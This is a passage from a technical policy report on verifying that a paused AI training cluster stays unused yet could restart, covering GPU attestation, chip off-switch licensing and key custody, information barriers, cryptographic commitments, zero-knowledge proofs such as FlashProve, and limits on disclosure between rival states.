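5. The verifier follows the chip's certificate back to the manufacturer and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, which rules out a recording of an old reply.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's approved values.

In practice, NVIDIA does much of the verifier's work. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, write that NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service receives the chip's report, fetches the approved values from a second NVIDIA service, checks the certificates with a third and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this arrangement.

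A matching fingerprint shows that the chip is running an approved version of the software, but not that this version is safe. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a fingerprint means little unless someone has audited the code.

### What a valid reply shows about a paused server

Suppose that inspectors record the certificates of all 16,000 chips in the example cluster before the shutdown. If a chip in a later restart test signs a fresh nonce with the registered key, the verifier has good evidence that it is the same chip. NVIDIA says that attestation also proves that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic firmware. The chip's reply can also show part of its configuration, such as whether its confidential-computing protections are on. The replica servers in the alleged export fraud would fail this test, because moving a sticker to a replica doesn't give it the original chip's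 key. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, ordinary processors and network chips can also attest.

None of this shows that the server can train a model. Signing takes very little computing, so a chip could sign even if a blocked cold plate would make it overheat ten minutes into a training job. All 16,000 chips could pass in a building with no network switches. A network card can prove its identity with a dirty fibre plugged into it, and spare parts in crates can't reply.

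The signature doesn't show where the chip is either, since an operator could forward the nonce to another building. Timing can narrow down the chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that measurements from 169 internet locations placed a server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. That is precise enough to detect most moves to another country but not a move across town.

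An attestation check may fail for reasons unrelated to the chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* traces one failure to a missing file and suggests trying a different driver version for others. For at least one error, however, it advises the user to get a replacement. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a false failure could cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. If one chip in 1,000 falsely failed, each check of the example cluster would produce 16 false failures. The verifier should therefore allow repeat attempts before it counts a server as inoperable.

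### Attesting while the power is off

A chip without power can't compute a signature. If a verifier sends a nonce to a cluster in cold storage and gets no reply, the chips may be intact but switched off, ruined, or in another country.

An AI chip must be woken before it can sign with its own key. A chip in cold storage also needs its rack filled with coolant first, so the best time to collect attestations is during a restart test, when crews have already done this. A test of 59 servers would give 472 signed replies from AI chips.

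Between tests, the management controller in each server could stay on, using the 500-watt supply described in the previous section. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a stronger version of this controller, which starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of other components, gives the server a verifiable identity and signs power readings. Such a controller could report every day that the server was still off. But it couldn't obtain a signature from a chip without power, and the operator might take the chips and leave the controller in the rack.

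The verifier could also attach an external device to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip, for example inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. If the device had its own battery, it could keep signing attestations throughout a shutdown, but its signature would show only that the enclosure was still closed.

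Self-destruction is a poor choice for hardware that someone hopes to restart, because condensation or a failing battery might trigger it and ruin a working chip. An enclosure that raised an alarm or erased its key would be safer.

| Method | What signs the reply | Evidence of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled wake-up | The AI chip | Moderate; strong if the chip also completes a test job | Needs power, coolant and staff |
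| Management controller | A small processor in the server | Weak | The AI chips may be dead or missing |
| External device | A processor attached to the chip or its enclosure | Weak | A sealed enclosure may hold a dead chip |

An agreement would probably use controllers or external devices for daily evidence of non-use, and occasional wake-ups for evidence of readiness.

### Expired certificates, replaced parts and lost services

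A healthy chip can fail attestation after a long shutdown because a certificate has expired. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the details a check can return about a certificate, including its expiry date, whether NVIDIA has revoked it and why. The verifier should look at these details as well as the overall result. Expiry is weak evidence of a problem, since the chip's key hasn't changed, but revocation is more serious because it may mean someone has stolen a key.

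A chip that spent three years in storage would report the firmware version it had before the shutdown, which the manufacturer might no longer approve. The verifier could accept that first report as proof of the chip's identity, then ask for a second one after the operator had updated the firmware.

A replacement chip has a new key, so its reply won't match the register until someone adds that key. Inspectors can record the chip's serial number during supervised maintenance, but they can't confirm its identity until the next wake-up. Having every spare chip attest before storage would be simpler.

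The manufacturer's verification service may not last as long as the pause. Intel's service can check its own processors and NVIDIA's chips together, but it forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Intel says that if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, its own service issues no result, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. Over ten years, NVIDIA could retire its service for old chips, go out of business or receive a government order to stop serving a foreign customer. Nobody could then confirm the chips' identity in the usual way, even if the chips still worked.

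The operator and the verifier could prepare for this by saving the certificates, approved values, revocation records and verification software before the shutdown. NVIDIA publishes its device certificates online. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* describes a downloadable file that contains a signed reply, its nonce and the certificates that connect the chip to its manufacturer. With the saved records, a verifier could check new replies offline, but it wouldn't know about later revocations and couldn't approve new firmware on the manufacturer's behalf.

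### Trust in the chip maker

NVIDIA designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the firmware, publishes the approved values and runs the service that checks the chips' measurements against those values. A verifier who relies on this system has to trust NVIDIA and any government that can compel it. If China were checking an American cluster this way, it would have to rely on an American company to certify the American claim.

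Cloud customers have a similar problem. The Trusted Computing Group says that collusion is less likely when separate companies make the chips and run the cloud, but cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. It also says that unexplained software fingerprints offer no meaningful assurance if a state forces a cloud company to install compromised software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. One of its open research problems is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that the layout matches the published design. The paper also warns that insecure chips may need replacing, which would defeat the purpose of preserving an old cluster.

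Some methods depend less on the manufacturer. The location check in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* needs no vendor key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between them. Before a sale, someone runs test functions on each chip and records the results. Later, trusted servers have the chip run the same functions again and check both the answer and the response time. For chips already in use, inspectors might be able to record the fingerprints just before a shutdown, but they would need to know whether years in storage alter the fingerprints.

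Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that physical attacks on protected chips have been documented. A signature made with a stolen key is still valid, so checking it won't reveal the theft. Each chip has its own key, so one stolen key would let an operator imitate one chip, not 16,000, but the theft of a manufacturer's signing key would be much worse.

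### Locks that require permission

Attestation improves security only if the verifier can withhold something, often a decryption key, after a failed check. NVIDIA describes software that releases a secret only if a chip's evidence passes evaluation. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a draft standard that applies the same idea to model weights. A key broker checks the attestation and encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested job can use it. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says the exchange worked on an NVIDIA H100, but the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks.

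During a pause, an operator could encrypt its checkpoints and leave the key with a broker. It then couldn't continue the old run without permission, but it could still start a new one on the same chips. Preventing a new run requires a lock on the chips.

Plan A would eventually put remote locks on the chips in registered data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, cryptographic software would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest related controls, including chip licences and automatic shutdown of clusters above a computing threshold. They acknowledge that some of these controls, particularly those that need new hardware, are not ready for use.

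Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across a chip, each in charge of a simple but essential operation such as addition or routing data. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and stops its part of the chip from working.
2. The block generates a nonce, which the operator sends to the key holder.
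3. If the key holder approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. To get round the lock, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The blocks would have to be part of the chip from the start, so the example cluster would need a firmware lock instead. Petrie considers firmware locks the fastest kind to deploy but warns that an attacker might need to defeat only one component.

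A license for a fixed number of operations would suit restart tests. The key holder could license enough operations for one hour of work, after which the chips would stop even if the operator refused to switch them off. This would address one of a rival's main objections to a full-scale test.

However, the extra circuits could make chips less reliable after storage. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the shutdown, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of losing at least one. About 154 of 2,000 eight-chip servers would then contain a faulty chip. The operator could still keep its promise of 90 percent of former speed, but only if all other faults disabled no more than about 46 additional servers.

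### How key custody determines restart time

In Petrie's main design, the key holder can't sign licences in advance, because the chips create their nonces only after they power on. In the 40-day schedule for the example cluster, the servers don't start until day 31. If the key holder has already agreed to the restart, the licences might take a few hours. If the key holder starts considering the request on day 31 and takes 14 days, the restart takes 54 days, slightly longer than the 52 allowed in Gan's model at month 12.

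Delivering the licences could also delay the restart. With 10,000 blocks on each of 16,000 chips, the key holder would have to sign 160 million nonces. At 64 bytes each, the signatures would total about ten gigabytes and take more than nine days to send over the 100-kilobit link suggested earlier for limiting secret training. Someone would probably have to carry them in on a disk, which Petrie includes as an emergency option. Licensing would continue after the restart, because a server's allowance resets to zero whenever it reboots.

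A single key holder can usually respond fastest. But if the operator's own government holds the key, the lock does little to reassure a rival. If the rival holds it, the rival can break the pause and then refuse to let the honest side restart, which would make even a cluster in perfect condition useless as a deterrent.

Under Plan A, each country has a veto that can halt the other's declared chips. If one side attempted a breakout on its declared chips, the honest side could halt them instead of restarting its own. But the veto wouldn't affect hidden chips, and the cheater could use its own veto to halt the honest side's declared chips. The reserve that each country keeps in case the deal fails would therefore have to work without the other's permission.

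*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. For example, the United States, China and a neutral body could each hold a key, with any two enough to issue a licence. Suppose each holder independently has a 90 percent chance of responding within a day. The chance of getting a licence that day is 90 percent with one holder, 81 percent with two if both must approve, and about 97 percent with three if any two are enough.

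The difference is larger for lost keys. If each holder has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its only copy, the chance that the chips are permanently locked after ten years is about 10 percent with one holder, 18 percent if two holders are both needed, and 2.6 percent if any two of three holders are enough. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

If the lock required any two of three keys, the neutral body would decide any dispute between the United States and China. It would need clear rules for doing so, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* already criticizes Plan A for lacking decision procedures.

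Either the permission or the lock could expire automatically. In Petrie's design the permission expires, so the chips stop if the key holders no longer cooperate. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't interrupt honest work. That is a long time for a large cluster, since the example cluster could reach the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run in about 17.5 hours.

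If the lock expires instead, the operator can restart on an agreed date unless the parties extend the pause. A chip that has been off for years can't reliably determine the date, but a variant of Petrie's design could avoid this problem because it builds each nonce from a block's identity number and a counter, which makes the next nonce predictable. Both countries could sign the next set of licences at the start of the pause and leave them with a custodian, who would release them on the agreed date or after a proven breakout. Petrie doesn't propose this use. A thief could use the licences to unlock the chips early, but only for the number of operations the licences covered.

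The waiting times below are rough judgements.

| Custody | Wait for permission | After a rival's breakout | If one key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's government | Hours | The operator can restart | Chips stay locked without a backup |
| Rival | Unpredictable | The rival can refuse | Chips stay locked without a backup |
| Both countries | Days to weeks | The rival can refuse | Chips stay locked without a backup |
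| Any two of three holders | Hours to days | The neutral body can approve | The other two can still issue licences |
| Licences signed in advance | Hours after the agreed date | The custodian can release them early | The signed licences still work |

### Lucid's prototype

In the testbed mentioned earlier, Lucid Computing is adding its controller and other monitoring devices to two eight-chip H100 servers. The first system is meant to check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. A separate device inside the cluster compares the evidence with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computation from power readings to within 10 percent and to detect an unauthorised move.

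The team attacking the system will try to fake attestations and power readings, among other methods, and Lucid won't see the test plan beforehand. But none of the three checks tests whether an idle server would still work. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty, and nobody has yet worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under the plan would be ready in one to two years. That looks optimistic for a system that rival states would trust, since Lucid has allowed 18 months to build and attack a system for 16 chips.

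### Objections to tracking and kill switches

China has already objected to functions less intrusive than Plan A's locks. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited claims that the company could track its chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

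That act, introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. An analysis from Fudan University cites it as a sign that the United States may want to monitor exported chips throughout their working lives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location reports could also help owners prove that they haven't passed chips to restricted organisations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. Plan A could not offer that reassurance, because its locks are meant to disable chips.

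Ordinary attestation also involves some tracking. NVIDIA says its verification service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. A Chinese operator that used the service to prove readiness would give an American company a list of its chips and clues to their locations. A verifier that both countries ran offline would avoid this.

Plan A's locks would at least apply to both countries. But in Petrie's design, the public keys are part of the circuitry, so the United States and China would have to choose them before a factory made the chips. They would also have to take apart a sample of finished chips to check that nobody had added a key of their own.

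## What each check reveals and how to limit it

Checks other than attestation can also reveal more than the verifier needs. A bank or a rival state may only want to know whether the example cluster could restart in 30 days, but the evidence can also expose the cluster's design, speed and weak points.

### The secrets at stake

| Secret | Why it matters | Checks that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
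| Number and type of chips | Shows how much compute the operator has | Declarations, serial-number counts, attestation, power readings at full load |
| Network layout | Could help a competitor build a faster cluster, or a saboteur choose a target | Tracing cables, taps on the interconnect, full-scale tests |
| Performance | Shows how efficiently the operator trains | Timed reference jobs, especially alongside power readings |
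| Fault rates and spares | Show how long the cluster could keep running without new parts | Repair records, repeated tests, failed attestations |
| Site security | Helps thieves and saboteurs | Visits, camera footage, interviews |
| Customer data | Disclosure could break contracts and privacy laws | Network taps, access to storage, memory that nobody has wiped |
| Checkpoints | A copy gives a rival the model | Any test that connects the operator's storage |
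| Training methods | Could save a competitor months of experiments | Recordings of real jobs, software inspections, interviews with engineers |

A verifier can sometimes work out a secret figure from harmless ones. Suppose the operator declares what type of chip it has but not how many. An eight-chip H100 server typically draws 7.92 kilowatts while training, so if all the servers together draw 15.8 megawatts in a full-scale test, the operator probably has about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips.

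States have strategic information to protect as well as trade secrets. A War on the Rocks article on monitoring between the United States and China warns that inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work.

A pause makes some secrets easier to protect. An idle cluster serves no customers, so the operator can move their data elsewhere before anyone visits. It also runs no experiments whose timing or power use might reveal a training method. But the verifier can't judge readiness without learning something about the chips, the network and the faults.

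### Testing the cluster without opening a checkpoint

The verifier can test a restart without the operator's model by supplying a public program that starts from random numbers. The operator can keep its checkpoints on disconnected disks in a locked room while the test shows whether the chips, network and cooling can support training at the promised speed.

Running the public program doesn't prove that the original run could continue. To continue it, the operator also needs an undamaged checkpoint, the key that decrypts it, the training data and a version of the original program that still works on the repaired cluster. Besides the model's weights, the checkpoint has to include the running averages that training programs usually save to determine the size of each update. Without them, the model may get worse for a while before it improves. The original program could also strain the network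 in ways that the public one doesn't.

Losing the old run could delay the model more than the restart does. If a 90-day run had ten days left, a cluster that restarted on day 30 would finish the model around day 40 with the checkpoint and around day 120 without it.

The operator could narrow this gap without showing anyone the checkpoint. Before the shutdown, it would load the checkpoint on isolated servers and train for a few steps while a sealed device recorded the loss, a measure of the model's errors. In a later test, the operator would repeat those steps, and the device would report only whether the loss matched. This is an inference, not a published procedure. The steps are real training, so the agreement would have to permit them and require the operator to erase the result.

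### Information barriers

The sealed device in that example is an information barrier, equipment that takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed result. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector would like to measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead. But the gamma-ray energies reveal the plutonium's composition, and a detailed measurement could reveal parts of the warhead's design.

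From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution in the Trilateral Initiative. They put a radiation detector and a simple computer inside a shielded enclosure. The computer checked whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed mass of it. Inspectors saw only red or green lights.

The host of such an inspection fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. To address both concerns, the two sides design the device together and keep it simple enough to examine fully. They build identical copies, and the inspector randomly chooses one to use and others to dismantle. The inspector also tests the device on a sample that should pass and one that should fail. After the real measurement, the host keeps the device because it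 may still contain secret data.

Suppose there are 20 copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles ten. A host that rigged a single copy would succeed only if the inspector happened to use that one, a 5 percent chance. Rigging more copies wouldn't help, because the inspector would be more likely to find a rigged one. The host can dismantle some of the remaining nine to look for hidden transmitters.

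For the example cluster, a sealed computer could receive the results of a restart test and show a green light if at least 1,800 servers reached the agreed speed within 30 days, and a red light if not. To test the red light, the verifier could have the operator disconnect 201 servers, leaving 1,799.

A green light proves only what the device measures. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium can pass a composition and mass test without being a warhead, and 1,800 borrowed servers could pass a speed test. A stricter method compares the object with one that both sides accept as genuine. For servers, the device could store each rack's speed from before the shutdown and later report only whether the racks still matched. This would make it harder to swap in different servers, but the verifier would still need seals or inspectors in the hall.

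### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment lets the operator fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, or never. The operator adds a long random number, called a salt, to the data and calculates a fingerprint of the two together. Anyone with the fingerprint can later check that the operator hasn't changed the data, but can't recover the data from the fingerprint.

The salt is essential because many facts about a cluster are easy to guess. If the operator published an unsalted fingerprint of its chip count, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every number up to a million in about a second and find the match.

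The operator of the example cluster could commit to a separate record for each server, with its serial number, location and known faults. It would then combine the 2,000 fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until only one was left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator prove that any record belongs to the original list by supplying the record, its salt and 11 other fingerprints, which take up about 350 bytes. A verifier who drew 59 servers would see their records but not the other 1,941. Adding blank records wouldn't hide the size of the cluster for long, because the verifier could estimate it from the share of blanks in a random sample.

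A commitment to a checkpoint works the same way. At one gigabyte a second, an isolated machine could recalculate the fingerprint of a two-terabyte checkpoint in about 33 minutes and report only whether it matched. A match would show that the file was unchanged, but the operator might have committed to two terabytes of random numbers instead of a checkpoint. To rule this out, the machine could fingerprint the same copy that the operator used in the loss test.

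### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

In 2014 physicists at Princeton proposed a way to check warheads without ever recording their secrets. Neutrons pass through the object into detectors that count them. The host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only that predictable total, but a fake produces uneven totals. The inspector chooses which detectors to use with each object, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.

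This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. A digital one could show that at least 1,800 of the 2,000 committed server records list a working machine, without revealing which ones. But it would check only the records, so it would still be valid if engineers had listed dead servers as working.

Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype released in November 2026, gives an idea of what such proofs cost for AI. It proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and then makes a proof for each reply, which anyone can check on an ordinary processor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters:

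| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | One second for about 110 tokens (pieces of text) on one H100 |
| Sending a proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

Making a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. At the lower figure, proving one hour of this processing by all 16,000 chips in the example cluster would occupy the same chips for three days.

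FlashProve is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At the speed Anthropic measured, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

FlashProve can verify a model's outputs, but it cannot show that a cluster is ready to restart. The prover needs only one 80-gigabyte GPU and a host machine with about 290 gigabytes of memory, so an operator could produce valid proofs on one working server even if the other 1,999 had corroded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher that proposes a different system, states that its proofs show that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work.

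During a pause, FlashProve would help more with the non-use claim. If an agreement let clusters keep serving users, proofs could show that the answers came from an approved model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". But the proofs wouldn't show what the rest of the chips were doing. Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed a more relevant kind of proof at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which would establish how much computation a training run had used.

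An operator might also use FlashProve to show that a model had survived the shutdown, by committing to the weights beforehand and later proving that a reply came from the same model. However, Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed model with four-bit weights. A training checkpoint holds more precise weights and the running averages, so the compressed copy could survive even if the checkpoint didn't.

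The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and it hides the model's weights but not its architecture. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas providers normally use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail the check. Ticong adds that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party, because a dishonest provider could commit to the wrong model.

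Song's system is meant to work with ordinary floating-point software by allowing a measured amount of rounding in each operation. But proving one reply from a small model took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to generate it. Song would limit the total time by proving only about 1 percent of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it would be far too loose for a treaty.

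### Neutral analysis rooms

Both sides can avoid most of this disclosure if they trust the same computer. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly trusted data centre that would run calculations without exposing the underlying data.

To support a readiness claim, the operator could bring its fault records, test timings and list of spares to a room in such a centre. An agreed program would work out whether the cluster could restart within 30 days, answer yes or no, and erase the data. Both sides would read the program beforehand. The records of 2,000 servers would fit on a laptop, so the room could be small, but recalculating parts of a reference job would also need AI chips.

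The agreement should fix the verifier's questions in advance. If the verifier could choose a new threshold each time, asking first whether more than 1,000 servers worked and then whether more than 1,500 did, 11 answers would be enough to find the exact number out of 2,000.

IFP, a US think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry set up hardware testbeds and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could practise attacking an analysis room there before any state trusted it with secrets, but a rival would still need to examine the hardware for itself.

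### Fewer, later and less detailed reports

The simplest protection is to report less. One bit is enough information to answer one yes-or-no question, so twelve monthly pass-or-fail results carry at most 12 bits. If everyone expects the cluster to pass 95 percent of the time, the results carry only about 3.4 bits on average, because most are predictable.

By contrast, a power meter that takes one two-byte reading a second produces 2,592,000 readings, or about 41 million bits, in 30 days. Many readings repeat the one before, so the amount of useful information is much smaller, but it could still show when crews work, when pumps start and how quickly staff respond to a fault. Daily totals would cut the number of readings to 30.

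The number of bits a check reveals doesn't measure the harm they could do. For example, a single bit showing that the cluster can't restart may be more useful to an enemy than a year of humidity readings.

Reporting on several sites together hides some of the most sensitive details. An operator with ten clusters could report that at least nine would restart in time, without naming the one that might not. This protection is weaker if the rival has other sources. If the reported total falls from ten to nine in the same month that satellite images show cranes at one site, the rival can guess which cluster failed. War on the Rocks warns that even a series of aggregate attestations may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. An agreement could require the verifier to delete old data, but the operator should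 probably assume that a copy survives.

Delaying a report protects information that soon goes out of date. A verifier could publish a readiness result 60 days after the test, when the operator has had time to repair any faults. Evidence of a breakout must be reported sooner. In Gan's model at month 12, a leader with a one-month restart has only about 22 days to spare, so a longer reporting delay would undermine the agreement. Non-use alarms should go out immediately, even if the details of readiness tests come later.

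### What timing and failures still reveal

A pass-or-fail system can leak information through how long a result takes. Anthropic warns that how long FlashProve takes to make a proof could reveal something about the weights, according to Infobae. In a restart test, a pass announced on day 12 suggests a much healthier cluster than a pass announced on day 29. Announcing every result on day 45 would remove this clue, although the cluster's heat and power use might still show a rival when the servers started.

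Missing results also reveal information. Song points out that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure discloses something about the hidden computation, and an observer who collects enough failures can tell one secret from another. Whether a proof arrives, when it arrives and how large it is should therefore not depend on secrets. Song's target is for an honest service to fail at most about once in a million replies.

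A restart test can't meet that standard, because it is meant to reveal something the operator may want to hide. If the test fails, a rival learns that the cluster can't be used to respond to a breakout until it is repaired, so the best time to attempt a breakout is before the repair. The reason for the failure is even more sensitive. If the whole site was waiting for one power transformer, a saboteur who learned this would know what to destroy after the repair. Passing the test is also a military risk, because it identifies a cluster worth attacking before a breakout.

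The operator might want to keep failures private, but the rival would treat silence as failure. A pass would also be weaker evidence if the operator could repeat the test until it succeeded. One compromise is to allow a single retest within a fixed period and report only the final result. Faults that take a few days to repair would stay secret, while those that take months, and matter more for deterrence, would still be revealed. A dishonest operator could use the time before the retest to swap in working servers, so the seals would have to stay in place until then.

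### Can more assurance reduce security?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have helped settle doubtful cases, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

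War on the Rocks connects this episode with Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is rare. States need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the other side could exploit in a later crisis or war. The inspected state may then be safer without the agreement.

The conflict between verification and secrecy is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are fixed and fairly easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A running AI cluster falls between the two because it is large and visible but can do many kinds of work. A paused cluster in its own building is closer to a silo because inspectors only have to confirm that it is unplugged.

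Readiness is harder to prove safely because a state might want to hide how quickly it can restart its compute, and no equipment can prove this to a rival without revealing it.

However, a state that relies on the threat of a restart wants its rival to know that the threat is real. It benefits from proving that it can restart within 30 days, as long as it can hide how, including which transformer, crew and spare parts it depends on. An information barrier can let it do both. A state that couldn't restart in time would have more to lose from a test and might refuse one.

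War on the Rocks proposes a general requirement that it calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that whether this can work for frontier compute against a hostile state is conjecture. It also expects that better analysis will detect more violations but extract more secrets from innocent data, and that hiding data will leave uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand further access.

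Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. Their five-year estimate for verifying data-centre computing already assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and eventually enabled the 1987 missile treaty. Their recommended practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state could also leave its most sensitive clusters out of its readiness claim, since it only has to prove that it has enough capacity to deter a breakout. It would still have to prove that those clusters weren't in use.

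The argument against transparency is persuasive when the verifier wants continuous raw data or unlimited visits, but much weaker when the verifier asks only a few fixed questions, because the rival then learns little beyond what the operator has reason to show it.

### Three packages for the example cluster

The three packages below are a construction for the example cluster, not a published proposal.

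In the low-disclosure package, sealed rack meters give a yes-or-no answer each month on whether the racks stayed unused. Once a year, neutral specialists test 240 random servers and report a pass if no more than 16 are dead. Together, these results disclose at most 13 bits a year. The sample would involve about 160 racks, which would take the 25 cooling crews about two weeks to prepare.

The medium-disclosure package replaces the sample with a yearly full-scale restart on a public job. An information barrier shows whether the cluster reached 90 percent of its former speed within 30 days, and the verifier announces the result on a fixed date. The operator also commits to its server records and checkpoint before the shutdown, and a later test in a neutral analysis room shows whether the checkpoint has changed. To pass, the operator would need at least 50 cooling crews instead of 25.

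The high-disclosure package adds minute-by-minute power readings, full repair records, visits by the rival's inspectors and a few supervised steps of the original run.

A bank would probably accept the low-disclosure package. The operator's own government might insist on high disclosure, since it has to plan around the real restart time and can learn the details without helping a rival. Between rivals, medium disclosure seems the best compromise. Low disclosure leaves out the network, and the threat to restart isn't credible without it, while high disclosure would give the other side a list of targets.

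| Package | What it proves | What it reveals | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low disclosure | No large-scale use outside agreed tests; very probably, more than 90 percent of servers work | Up to 13 yes-or-no answers a year, the test dates and the cluster's approximate size | The network, the restart time, the checkpoint and very small-scale use |
| Medium disclosure | The whole cluster can train at the promised speed within 30 days; the checkpoint file is unchanged | Whether the cluster met its deadline, its approximate power use and, to neutral specialists, some of its layout | Whether the original run would continue, what has failed since the last test and whether the cluster could restart faster |
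| High disclosure | All of the above, and that the original run can continue for at least a few steps | Fault rates, spare parts, staffing, layout and the parts that limit restart speed | Undeclared clusters, faults that take weeks to appear and whether the cluster could restart faster |
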